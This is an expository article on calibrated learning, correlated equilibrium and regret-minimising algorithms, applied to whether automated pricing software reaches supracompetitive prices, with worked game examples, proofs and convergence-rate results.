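# Calibrated learning agents, correlated equilibrium and algorithmic collusion

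## Background on forecasts, equilibria and collusion

Many firms let software set their prices. A typical pricing program tracks what rivals charge, predicts what they will charge next, and picks the price that looks most profitable. Once several sellers in one market do this, the programs are largely forecasting one another. Suppose their forecasts agree with the record of what rivals charged, and each program responds sensibly to its forecasts. Where does their joint behaviour settle, and do buyers pay more than they would in a competitive market? The same questions arise when people use software agents to bid or bargain.

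Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if agents make calibrated forecasts of each other's behaviour and choose the most profitable response, their record of play approaches the set of outcomes that game theorists call correlated equilibria. Whether buyers lose out depends on which correlated equilibria a given market has, and on whether real pricing software resembles the agents in the theorem.

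### Calibrated forecasts

The standard example of calibration is weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated, in the sense of *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they put the chance of rain at 30%, and their other stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in the same way.

Calibration is a weak requirement. As Dawid points out, a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would also meet it. In a town where it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A more demanding test compares forecasts with frequencies on a subset of days, chosen using only what the forecaster already knew, such as the days that follow a rainy one. The 50% forecast fails this test badly, because it never rains on those days.

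In a game, a rival's action takes the place of rain. Each round the agent issues a forecast $p$, which lists a probability $p_j$ for each action $j$ open to the rival. Let $N(p,t)$ be the number of rounds up to round $t$ in which the agent issued exactly that forecast, and let $\rho(p,j,t)$ be the fraction of those rounds in which the rival played $j$. Foster and Vohra call the forecasts calibrated if, for every action $j$,

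$$\sum_p \left|\rho(p,j,t)-p_j\right|\frac{N(p,t)}{t}\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The calibration score weights each forecast's error by how often the agent issued that forecast, so one issued twice in a million rounds can be very wrong and barely affect the score.

### Best responses and equilibria

Take two shops that sell similar goods. Every week each shop either holds its usual price or discounts, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs, with the row shop's first, are these:

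| | Other shop holds | Other shop discounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Discount** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A shop that discounts alone earns slightly more than it would by holding its price, and it takes most of the other shop's trade. If both discount, neither earns anything. These payoffs come from the game of chicken in Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. The one-week game is called the stage game, and the shops play it repeatedly.

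A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round, given a forecast of what the other player will do. If a shop believes its rival will hold with probability $q$, holding pays $6q+2(1-q)=2+4q$ and discounting pays $7q$. Its best response is therefore to discount when $q$ is above 2/3 and hold when $q$ is below 2/3. At 2/3, both actions pay 14/3, or about 4.67.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one shop discounts and earns 7 while the other holds and earns 2. In the third, each shop independently holds with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3 on average.

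Why should anyone expect real players to end up at one of these? Aumann found the usual justification circular: one player should play its part only if it believes the other will, and the other only if it believes the first will. He proposed a weaker requirement. Imagine an umpire who draws a pair of actions from a publicly known distribution and tells each player its own action and nothing else. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, having heard its recommendation, gains by doing something different while the other obeys. With $p_{jk}$ for the probability of the pair $(j,k)$ and $h_{jk}$ for the row player's payoff, the condition on the row player is

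$$\sum_k (h_{jk}-h_{qk})\,p_{jk}\ge 0 \quad\text{for every recommended } j \text{ and alternative } q,$$

and the column player faces the mirror image.

Suppose the umpire draws hold–hold with probability 1/2 and each of the two one-sided discounts with probability 1/4. There are two conditions to check.

- A shop told to discount knows that the other was told to hold. Obeying pays 7 and holding would pay 6, so it obeys.
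- A shop told to hold infers that the other is holding with probability $\frac{1/2}{3/4}=2/3$. Obeying pays $6\cdot\frac23+2\cdot\frac13=\frac{14}{3}$, and discounting would pay $7\cdot\frac23=\frac{14}{3}$. It has nothing to gain by disobeying.

Each shop earns $\frac12\cdot 6+\frac14\cdot 7+\frac14\cdot 2=5.25$, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Because the second condition holds with equality, if the umpire moved any more weight from the one-sided discounts to hold–hold, a shop told to hold would be better off discounting.

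The shops can earn a higher profit without discounting less often. In Aumann's own example, the umpire gives weight 1/3 to each of the same three outcomes, and each shop earns 5. Each shop discounts in a third of the weeks, as often as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. All of the gain comes from never discounting in the same week, so buyers lose the occasional week in which both shops are cheap.

An umpire cannot make every arrangement stable. Aumann also considers a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which one action gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Two players could share the gains by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom, but the player chosen to lose would always do better by refusing. No correlated equilibrium of that game therefore includes the action with the lower payoff. The behavior of calibrated sellers depends heavily on whether ordinary price competition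 is more like hold-or-discount or the prisoner's dilemma.

Foster and Vohra attribute the correlation in their result to players' ability to condition on previous play, so a shared history can replace a real umpire.

### Regret

Plenty of pricing algorithms make no explicit forecasts, and one can still judge them by what they earned. Write $a^i$ for the action an agent played in round $i$, and $u_a^i$ for what action $a$ would have earned in that round with everyone else's behaviour unchanged. External regret compares the agent's earnings over $n$ rounds with those of the best single action:

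$$R_{\text{ext}}=\frac1n\max_a\sum_{i=1}^n\big[u_a^i-u_{a^i}^i\big].$$

Swap regret allows a finer correction. It asks how much more the agent would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with the best substitute for it. With $f$ for the rule that assigns the substitutes,

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\frac1n\max_f\sum_{i=1}^n\big[u_{f(a^i)}^i-u_{a^i}^i\big].$$

In work on pricing, the same quantity is called calibrated regret, as in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025).

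In a four-week example of the hold-or-discount game, both shops hold in the first two weeks, only the rival discounts in the third, and only our shop discounts in the fourth. Our shop earns 6 + 6 + 2 + 7 = 21. Holding throughout would have earned 20 and discounting throughout 21, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is also zero, since discounting in the three weeks when it held would have earned 14, the same as it earned by holding.

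These four weeks reproduce the umpire's weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the match with the earlier calculation is no accident. Imagine an umpire who picks a past round at random and tells each player what it did in that round. The regret inequalities then turn into equilibrium inequalities. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses this argument to show that players have no swap regret exactly when their empirical distribution of play, meaning the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred, is a correlated equilibrium. If they merely have no external regret, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action $a'$:

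$$\mathbb{E}\,[U(a,b)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,[U(a',b)]\quad\text{for every } a'.$$

With only two actions the two conditions are equivalent, but with three they can differ. Hartline gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 to both players. Suppose an umpire picks scissors–paper or paper–scissors with equal probability. Each player averages zero, and no fixed action does better, since rock also averages zero and always playing paper or scissors does worse because of the ties. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows the opponent will play scissors and would do better with rock, so each player has no external regret but high swap regret.

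Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The coarse set also includes other outcomes, some of which can be worse for buyers.

### Two model markets

Hold-or-discount is handy for arithmetic but has no actual prices in it. Most research on algorithmic pricing uses one of two models that do.

In Bertrand competition, two sellers offer the same product at the same unit cost, and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. At any shared price above cost, each seller can take the whole market by cutting its price by a penny. The competitive price, meaning the price in the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, therefore equals cost, and sellers make no profit. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses this model as its base case.

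Logit demand is gentler. The products differ somewhat, so the dearer seller keeps some of its customers. In the version that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the standard test bed, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

at price $p_i$. Here $a_i$ is the quality of its product, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ a measure of how different the products are; as $\mu$ shrinks towards zero the products become perfect substitutes. The baseline has two sellers, a unit cost of 1, quality 2, $a_0=0$ and $\mu=1/4$. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give the resulting competitive price as about 1.473 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, as about 1.925. Competition here still leaves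 a healthy margin over cost.

Under the formula, if both sellers charge 1.925, each serves about 36% of potential customers and earns about 0.337 a round. If one seller cuts its price to its best response, roughly 1.66, its profit rises to about 0.41, and its rival still serves about 22% of potential customers. Price competition is therefore softer in this market than under Bertrand competition, where the rival would lose all its customers.

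To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. Zero means full competition and one means full monopoly. Some authors, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso among them, build the same ratio from prices, and the two scales are not interchangeable. Profit flattens out near the monopoly price, so in the baseline logit market a price exactly halfway between competitive and monopoly already delivers about 70% of the profit gain.

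### Tacit collusion

So far every agent has looked only one round ahead. Sellers who care about later rounds can also keep prices up through tacit collusion. They make no agreement, but nobody cuts prices because each expects a cut today to bring retaliation tomorrow. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for this to work. The retaliation must cost the price-cutter more than the cut earned, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to retaliate. Returning permanently to the competitive price always meets the second condition, since at that price no seller gains by doing anything else.

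Suppose two Bertrand sellers share a monopoly profit of 1 each round, and each values a unit of profit in the next round at $\delta$ units now. This $\delta$ is the discount factor. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

$$\tfrac12\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots)=\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)} .$$

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes the whole profit of 1 once and then earns nothing. Undercutting gains nothing when $\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}\ge 1$, or $\delta\ge\frac12$. At $\delta=0.95$, the value Calvano and colleagues use, keeping the collusive price is worth 10 and undercutting is worth 1. With $n$ sellers, each seller's share falls to $1/n$ and the threshold rises to $1-1/n$, so three sellers need a discount factor of at least 2/3. Calvano and colleagues put the two-seller threshold at about 0.4 in their baseline logit market, where punishment is milder but undercutting also gains less.

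These thresholds are easy to meet. A discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per round, and sellers who reprice every week face far lower rates, so impatience rarely prevents collusion. However, an agent that best-responds only to the current round, like the calibrated agents of Foster and Vohra, behaves as if $\delta$ were zero, so it compares 1 with 1/2 and cuts its price. Even for patient sellers, Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory offers little guidance on whether a particular industry will reach a collusive equilibrium, or which one.

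### When a high price counts as collusion

Economists call any price above the competitive level supracompetitive, whatever its cause, but they disagree about what counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues insist that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes high prices worth keeping, because high prices could otherwise be the result of mistakes. Earlier simulations had found high prices even among algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anybody and may have failed to learn that cutting their prices would be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise labels high prices among memoryless algorithms "spurious collusion". *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which independent algorithms that arrive at supracompetitive prices are colluding.

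The narrow definition is hard to apply. A price war after a cut resembles punishment, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a real punishment scheme has to make deviating unprofitable, including in cleverer ways than a single round of undercutting. The difference between runs that meet the definition and runs that don't can also be very small. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated a more advanced type of learning algorithm and found that punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36% of runs. Where punishments did not support the high prices, the available gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent. It seems odd to call one group collusion and the other a mistake over so small a difference, and buyers pay more than the competitive price in both.

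Hartline prefers to define competitive behaviour rather than collusion. One seller may post a high price to lead its rivals to do the same, and another may post the same price out of ignorance. An outsider cannot tell them apart, and neither is competing. He counts a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes over time, which each seller can ensure by itself and an auditor can estimate from data. Because the test is based on results, a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one passes if it happens to get the competitive one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept this strange consequence and show that an auditor with only observable data could not apply a definition based on the seller's design instead.

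## Why calibrated forecasters who best-respond reach correlated equilibrium

### The theorem and its proof

In Foster and Vohra's model, two players repeat a stage game with finitely many actions. In every round each player forecasts what the other will do and plays a best response to that forecast. When several actions tie, the player follows a fixed rule, such as taking the first one on a list. Let $D_t(x,y)$ be the share of the first $t$ rounds in which player 1 played $x$ and player 2 played $y$, and let $\Pi$ be the set of all correlated equilibria of the stage game. Foster and Vohra proved that if each player's forecasts are calibrated against the other's actual sequence of play, then

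$$\min_{D\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\;\left|D_t(x,y)-D(x,y)\right|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

For any margin you choose, the record of play eventually stays within that margin of some correlated equilibrium, though that equilibrium may change over time.

The proof covers each action of each player separately. Suppose that in the hold-or-discount game, shop A has held its price in 300 weeks.

1. In each of those weeks, shop A put the chance that shop B would hold at 2/3 or less, because otherwise it would have discounted.
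2. The forecasts that make holding a best response run from 0 to 2/3. Any average of such forecasts also lies between 0 and 2/3.
3. Say shop A's forecast was 0.5 in 100 of the weeks and 0.65 in the other 200. Because the forecasts are calibrated, shop B held in about 50 of the first group and 130 of the second. That makes 180 weeks out of 300, or 60%, which is also the average of the forecasts.
4. Holding is therefore a best response to 60%, the frequency with which shop B really did hold in the weeks when shop A held.

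With more than two actions, the same steps work because expected payoffs are linear in the forecast. If $x$ does at least as well as every alternative under two forecasts, it also does so under any mixture of them, so the forecasts that make $x$ a best response form a convex set. Write $M(x)$ for the forecasts at which the player actually plays $x$. With $N$ and $\rho$ as in the definition of calibration, the frequency of the other player's action $y$ in the rounds when the player chose $x$ is

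$$\frac{\sum_{p\in M(x)}\rho(p,y,t)\,N(p,t)}{\sum_{p\in M(x)}N(p,t)}\;\approx\;\frac{\sum_{p\in M(x)}p_y\,N(p,t)}{\sum_{p\in M(x)}N(p,t)} .$$

The approximation holds because the forecasts are calibrated. The right-hand side is an average of points in the convex set, so it is also in the set. This means $x$ is a best response to how the other player acted in the rounds where the player chose $x$, as correlated equilibrium requires. The same is true of every action of both players, except those whose share of the rounds shrinks to zero, which have probability zero in the limit.

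Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs or forecasting method. With three or more players, each must forecast the joint distribution of everyone else's actions. A seller who forecast two rivals separately could be right about how often each discounts and still miss that they always discount in the same week.

### What breaks without the conditions

The theorem fails without the fixed tie-breaking rule. Foster and Vohra's counterexample is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose each player forecasts a 50% chance that the other will show heads in every round, so both choices are always tied. If both players break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones, each shows heads half the time. Their forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated,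 and every action is a best response to them. But the coins always match, so the column player loses 1 every round. Swapping heads and tails throughout would have earned the column player 1 per round instead, so this pattern of play is not a correlated equilibrium.

The argument fails at step 3 if a player has no fixed rule for choosing among best responses. Calibration requires the forecast to match the opponent's average play only over all the rounds with that forecast. If the player responds to the same forecast with heads in some rounds and tails in others, the opponent's average play within each group can differ from the forecast. A fixed rule prevents this by keeping all the rounds with one forecast in the same group.

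The result also requires players to consider only their payoff in the current round. The two patient Bertrand sellers described earlier, who share a monopoly profit, do not. Each forecasts with certainty that the other will charge the monopoly price and is always right, so their forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But either seller could earn more in the current round by undercutting the other, so constant monopoly pricing is not a correlated equilibrium of the stage game.

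### Every correlated equilibrium is reachable

Foster and Vohra also proved a converse. In almost every game, for any correlated equilibrium, some calibrated forecasting rules lead the players to it. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible payoff tables.

The construction starts with a schedule of play whose long-run frequencies match the chosen correlated equilibrium. Whenever the schedule has a player choose $x$, that player forecasts the other's action frequencies conditional on $x$. The forecasts are calibrated because the schedule produces those frequencies, and $x$ is a best response to them by the definition of correlated equilibrium.

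The shops can reproduce the umpire's distribution that paid each of them 5.25 by repeating the four weeks from the regret example, in which both hold twice and then each discounts alone once. In the three weeks when shop A holds, it forecasts that shop B will hold with probability 2/3, and shop B holds in two of the three. In the week when shop A discounts, it forecasts with certainty that shop B will hold, and shop B does. Shop A's forecasts are calibrated and both its actions are best responses. The two actions tie at 2/3, where shop A holds under the fixed rule. The same is true of shop B.

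Suppose instead that shop A always forecasts that shop B will hold, and shop B always forecasts that shop A will discount. Shop A discounts forever and earns 7, shop B holds forever and earns 2, and both are again perfectly calibrated.

The mixed Nash equilibrium is a little harder to reach. There, each shop's forecast should be 2/3 whether the schedule has it hold or discount, and a fixed tie-breaking rule allows only one action at 2/3. Foster and Vohra's remedy is to shade the forecast slightly below 2/3 before holding and slightly above it before discounting, and to let the shading shrink over time. This works whenever each action is the only best response to some forecasts close to the tie. Here is a game in which it does not work:

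| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

It is a correlated equilibrium for the row player to mix equally between Top and Middle while the column player chooses Left, and each earns 2. But Top and Middle are best responses only when the row player is certain of Left, so shading the forecast cannot make the row player switch between them, and the tie-breaking rule must always choose the same one. If it chooses Top, the column player does better with Centre. Calibrated players can only end up at Bottom and Centre, where they earn 1 each.

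Such games are rare, so in practice the theorem and its converse together show that the possible long-run records of calibrated players are exactly the correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra add that assuming the record converges to a single distribution doesn't shrink this set, since the construction above already produces records that converge. Anyone predicting prices from calibration alone has to work out the market's correlated equilibria, and if there are many, calibration won't determine which one the players reach.

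### Shapley's game

Many natural ways of learning do not reach the set at all. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player takes the overall frequencies of the other's past actions as the forecast for the next round and plays a best response. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Miyasawa extended this in 1961 to games with two actions per player. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions each in which it fails:

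| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Under fictitious play, the players cycle through the six cells in which a player earns 1, in the order Top–Left, Top–Centre, Middle–Centre, Middle–Right, Bottom–Right, Bottom–Left. They stay in each cell longer than in the one before, so the frequencies never settle. The forecasts are also badly calibrated. During a long spell in which the column player always chooses Centre, the row player's forecast probability of Centre starts low and rises slowly, so it is too low in every round.

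Foster and Vohra showed that this failure extends to correlated equilibrium. Only one correlated equilibrium confines play to those six cells, and it gives each cell a weight of 1/6, so each player would use each action a third of the time. Fictitious play never comes close to this equilibrium because Shapley built his game so that the frequencies stay well away from one third.

Calibrated players can reach this equilibrium, and both do better in it than in the only Nash equilibrium, where they randomise evenly and independently over the three actions. Each earns 1/2 on average instead of 1/3. The entire difference comes from avoiding the three cells in which neither player earns anything, where independent players land a third of the time. The two shops gained in a similar way by never discounting in the same week.

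### Producing calibrated forecasts

One reason to suppose that forecasts are calibrated comes from Dawid's work on Bayesian forecasters, who start from a prior and update it. Such a forecaster assigns probability zero to the sequences of events on which their own forecasts would be miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra conclude that Bayesian players with a common prior expect to reach a correlated equilibrium. However, this only describes what the players expect, and a prior can be wrong.

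Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated whatever happens. Foster and Hart (2018) give the intuition in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. An opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecast could make it rain exactly when the forecast chance of rain was below 50%. Every forecast would then miss the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. Keeping the forecast secret would not help, because the opponent could compute it by running the same deterministic method.

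Randomising solves the problem, provided the opponent, who decides whether it rains, has to act before learning which forecast was drawn. Hart's lecture slides, *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics* (2018), sketch a short proof. With forecasts restricted to a finite grid and a fixed number of rounds, the forecaster and the opponent play a finite zero-sum game. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the grid, and would be calibrated up to the rounding. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that does as well without this knowledge. The proof shows that a calibrated method exists, but the method it implies is impractical to run.

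Foster and Vohra's own construction is practical and uses regret. They score each forecast by its squared distance from what happened. Suppose it rained on 70% of the days with a forecast of 40%. Announcing 70% on those days would have reduced the average squared error by $(0.7-0.4)^2=0.09$, so the forecaster regrets not having announced 70% instead of 40%. A forecaster with no such regrets must be calibrated, to within the spacing of the forecast grid.

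To keep the regrets small, let $R^{i\to j}$ be the accumulated regret for not having replaced forecast $i$ with forecast $j$. In each round the forecaster chooses forecast $i$ with probability $w^i$, where the probabilities satisfy

$$w^i\sum_j R^{i\to j}=\sum_j w^j R^{j\to i}\quad\text{for every } i .$$

The forecaster sets the probabilities of its forecasts so that regret, like a fluid, flows into each forecast as fast as it flows out. Whatever the opponent does next, the expected first-order changes in the regrets then cancel, leaving only small second-order terms. With $k$ forecasts on the grid, no regret exceeds $\sqrt{2kT}$ after $T$ rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. If the forecaster also refines the grid slowly enough, the calibration error goes to zero in probability. No opponent can prevent this, so a player can be calibrated without anyone's cooperation.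 If both players are calibrated, their record of play converges in probability to the set of correlated equilibria.

### Learning from regret without forecasts

If the forecasts come from a regret calculation, players might as well apply that calculation directly to their actions. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching, which does this. Suppose a player has just played action $j$. For every other action $k$, the player computes how much higher their average payoff would have been had they played $k$ each time they played $j$. The regret $R(j,k)$ is this increase, or zero if the change would not have helped. The player then switches to each $k$ with probability $R(j,k)/\mu$, where $\mu$ is a large constant, and otherwise repeats $j$.

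For example, suppose a shop discounted in four of the past ten weeks, including the latest, and its rival discounted in three of those four. If the shop had held instead in those four weeks, it would have earned 2 more in each of the three weeks when its rival discounted and 1 less in the other. The total gain would have been 5, or 0.5 a week over the ten weeks. With $\mu=20$, the shop stops discounting next week with probability $0.5/20$, or 2.5%.

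Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player does this, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The players make no forecasts and need not choose best responses, since any action that would have done better has some chance of being played. They do need some inertia, because in a game where two players only want to match each other, players who switched whenever they saw an improvement could keep swapping actions and never match. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe a version for players who observe only their own payoffs.

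An opponent who knows that a player uses regret matching can keep that player's regrets positive, which isn't possible against Foster and Vohra's method. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by having the player choose actions with probabilities that satisfy the same balance condition as in Foster and Vohra's forecasting method. Each player's regrets then vanish whatever the others do.

In 2007, Blum and Mansour found a more modular way to get the same protection, which turns any algorithm with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing swap regret. In Hartline's explanation, a player with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of the original algorithm, one for each action. In each round, copy $a$ recommends a probability distribution over all the actions. The player then finds a distribution $\alpha$ such that drawing a copy from $\alpha$, and then an action from that copy's recommendation, gives each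 action the same probability as $\alpha$ does.

Suppose the "hold" copy recommends holding with probability 0.9 and the "discount" copy recommends holding with probability 0.3. The player should hold with probability 0.75, because $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=0.75$. Each copy then receives the round's payoffs scaled by the probability of its own action, so the hold copy's payoffs are multiplied by 0.75.

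Because of the balancing, the player consults the hold copy exactly as often as it holds. The hold copy's external regret is therefore what the player could have gained by replacing "hold" with its best substitute. The player's swap regret is the sum of these regrets over all $k$ copies, so if each copy's external regret is at most $r$, the player's swap regret is at most $kr$. As the previous section explained, when players have no swap regret, their record of play is a correlated equilibrium. This gives a second proof that learning leads to correlated equilibrium, and it doesn't use forecasts.

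### What it means to converge

These results concern the record of play over all past rounds and do not imply that any player's behaviour settles down. In the four-week cycle of the two shops, prices go up and down forever while the record approaches fixed weights. In Shapley's game, players can cycle through the six cells indefinitely while their record of play gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium with equal weights.

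The record may also keep moving. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that under regret matching it either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises or leaves the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often. If it stayed in the set from some point on, all regrets would be zero, so the players would repeat the same actions forever. Otherwise, its departures from the set get smaller and smaller, but it may still drift from near one equilibrium to near another.

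### Shared forecasts lead to Nash equilibrium

Players can reach Nash equilibrium under smooth calibration, Foster and Hart's slightly weaker form of calibration, but only if they all use the same forecast. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts, such as 29.99% and 30.01%, which ordinary calibration checks separately. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Neither forecast is calibrated on its own, but the two are calibrated together because it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%.

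Oakes's impossibility result does not apply to smooth calibration, and Foster and Hart constructed a deterministic method that guarantees smooth calibration. An opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% cannot prevent it, because a forecaster can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01% and see rain on half the days. Because the method is deterministic, every player can run it separately and get the same forecast.

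*Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2004) had already used this idea with weak calibration, a closely related notion. All players see one public forecast of everybody's actions. Each player privately rounds it by a small random amount and plays a best response to the result. Given the forecast $f$, the players' choices are therefore independent, with joint distribution $\pi(f)$. Calibration requires $f$ to be close to $\pi(f)$ for any forecast in regular use. Such a forecast is an approximate Nash equilibrium, because the players independently play near-best responses to it and it closely matches how they play. They may move from one Nash equilibrium to another over time, so the empirical distribution of play approaches a mixture of them.

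Foster and Hart obtained a similar result with smooth calibration and smoothed best responses. For any $\varepsilon$, the players are within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium in at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of rounds. The proof does not work if each player uses a separate forecasting method.

Players who share a forecast end up with less correlated behaviour than players who forecast separately. A shared forecast already contains whatever there is to know about the round, so only private randomness remains. Separate forecasts can differ, and together they can give each player information the other lacks, as the umpire does. Hart calls this trade-off a "law of conservation of coordination": coordination must come in through either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

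The two shops earn a joint profit of 9 a week in either one-sided Nash equilibrium and about 9.33 in the mixed one, so no mixture of the three gives them more than about 9.33. With separate calibrated forecasts, they can earn 10.5.

### How many rounds it takes

Guaranteeing low swap regret can take a seller many rounds. With payoffs between 0 and $h$, the standard version of Blum and Mansour's method keeps swap regret below $2h\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$ after $n$ rounds, according to Hartline. To guarantee a swap regret of at most 5% of the largest payoff, a seller with $k = 10$ possible prices would need about 37,000 rounds, and one with 100 prices about 740,000. For a seller who reprices every hour, that is about four years and 84 years. The corresponding bound for external regret has no factor of $k$ under the root, so the same accuracy takes about 3,700 rounds with 10 prices and 7,400 with 100.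 These guarantees hold even against the most hostile opponent, and learning against ordinary rivals may well be faster.

Blum and Mansour asked whether the gap between the two kinds of regret was necessary. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, independently answered with algorithms that need only $(\log k)^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. As the number of actions $k$ grows, this is exponentially fewer rounds than earlier algorithms needed.

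The number of rounds the new algorithms need grows very quickly as the target swap regret shrinks. In Dagan and colleagues' version, a learner that reaches external regret $\varepsilon$ in $M$ rounds can be converted into one that reaches swap regret $\varepsilon+1/d$ in $M^d$ rounds, for any whole number $d$. For 100 prices and a swap regret of 10%, plugging in the bound for external regret gives more than $10^{50}$ rounds for every $d$, compared with about 180,000 for the older method. Both teams proved that any method that needs far fewer than $k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds must have an exponential dependence of this general kind. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) extends the lower bound to games that unfold as a tree of decisions, such as poker, where the number of strategies is enormous and the new algorithms are most useful.

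A second problem for sellers is that the fast algorithms measure regret as if the learner played its whole probability distribution in each round, while a seller has to post one actual price. Peng and Rubinstein note that for learners who commit to one action per round, the older rate, roughly proportional to the number of actions, is the best possible against an opponent who adapts.

Learning can be faster when all players run the same suitable algorithm, because each player's opponents then change their behaviour smoothly. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives a method that reduces the distance from correlated equilibrium in proportion to $\log T/T$ after $T$ rounds, rather than the usual $1/\sqrt T$. This rate is multiplied by a factor that grows as the number of players to the power 3/2 times the number of actions to the power 5/2. For two sellers with ten prices each,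 that factor is about 900 before any constants, so the faster rate helps only when high accuracy is needed.

Full calibration takes longer still. For a single yes-or-no event, the classical guarantee is an average error of $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, or a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ rounds. Nobody improved that exponent for over two decades. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, proved a bound with the exponent 0.66294, the first explicit exponent below 2/3. Ignoring constants, this would reduce the rounds needed for an average error of 5% from 8,000 to about 7,200.

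The harder problem is the number of outcomes. Older methods choose from a grid of possible forecasts. For one rival with ten prices, a grid in steps of 10 percentage points has 92,378 forecasts. Two such rivals have 100 joint outcomes, and the grid grows to more than 40 trillion forecasts. With $d$ outcomes, these methods need $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ rounds.

*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives the first method that needs only polynomially many rounds in $d$ at a fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to other kinds of forecast. In both, the exponent of $d$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

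Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of rounds needed to $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ with a simple algorithm. After each round, the forecaster stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the newest to the oldest. To make a forecast, it picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights. Peng also proved that at least $d^{\Omega(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds are necessary in the worst case, so no method can guarantee high accuracy in a number of rounds polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

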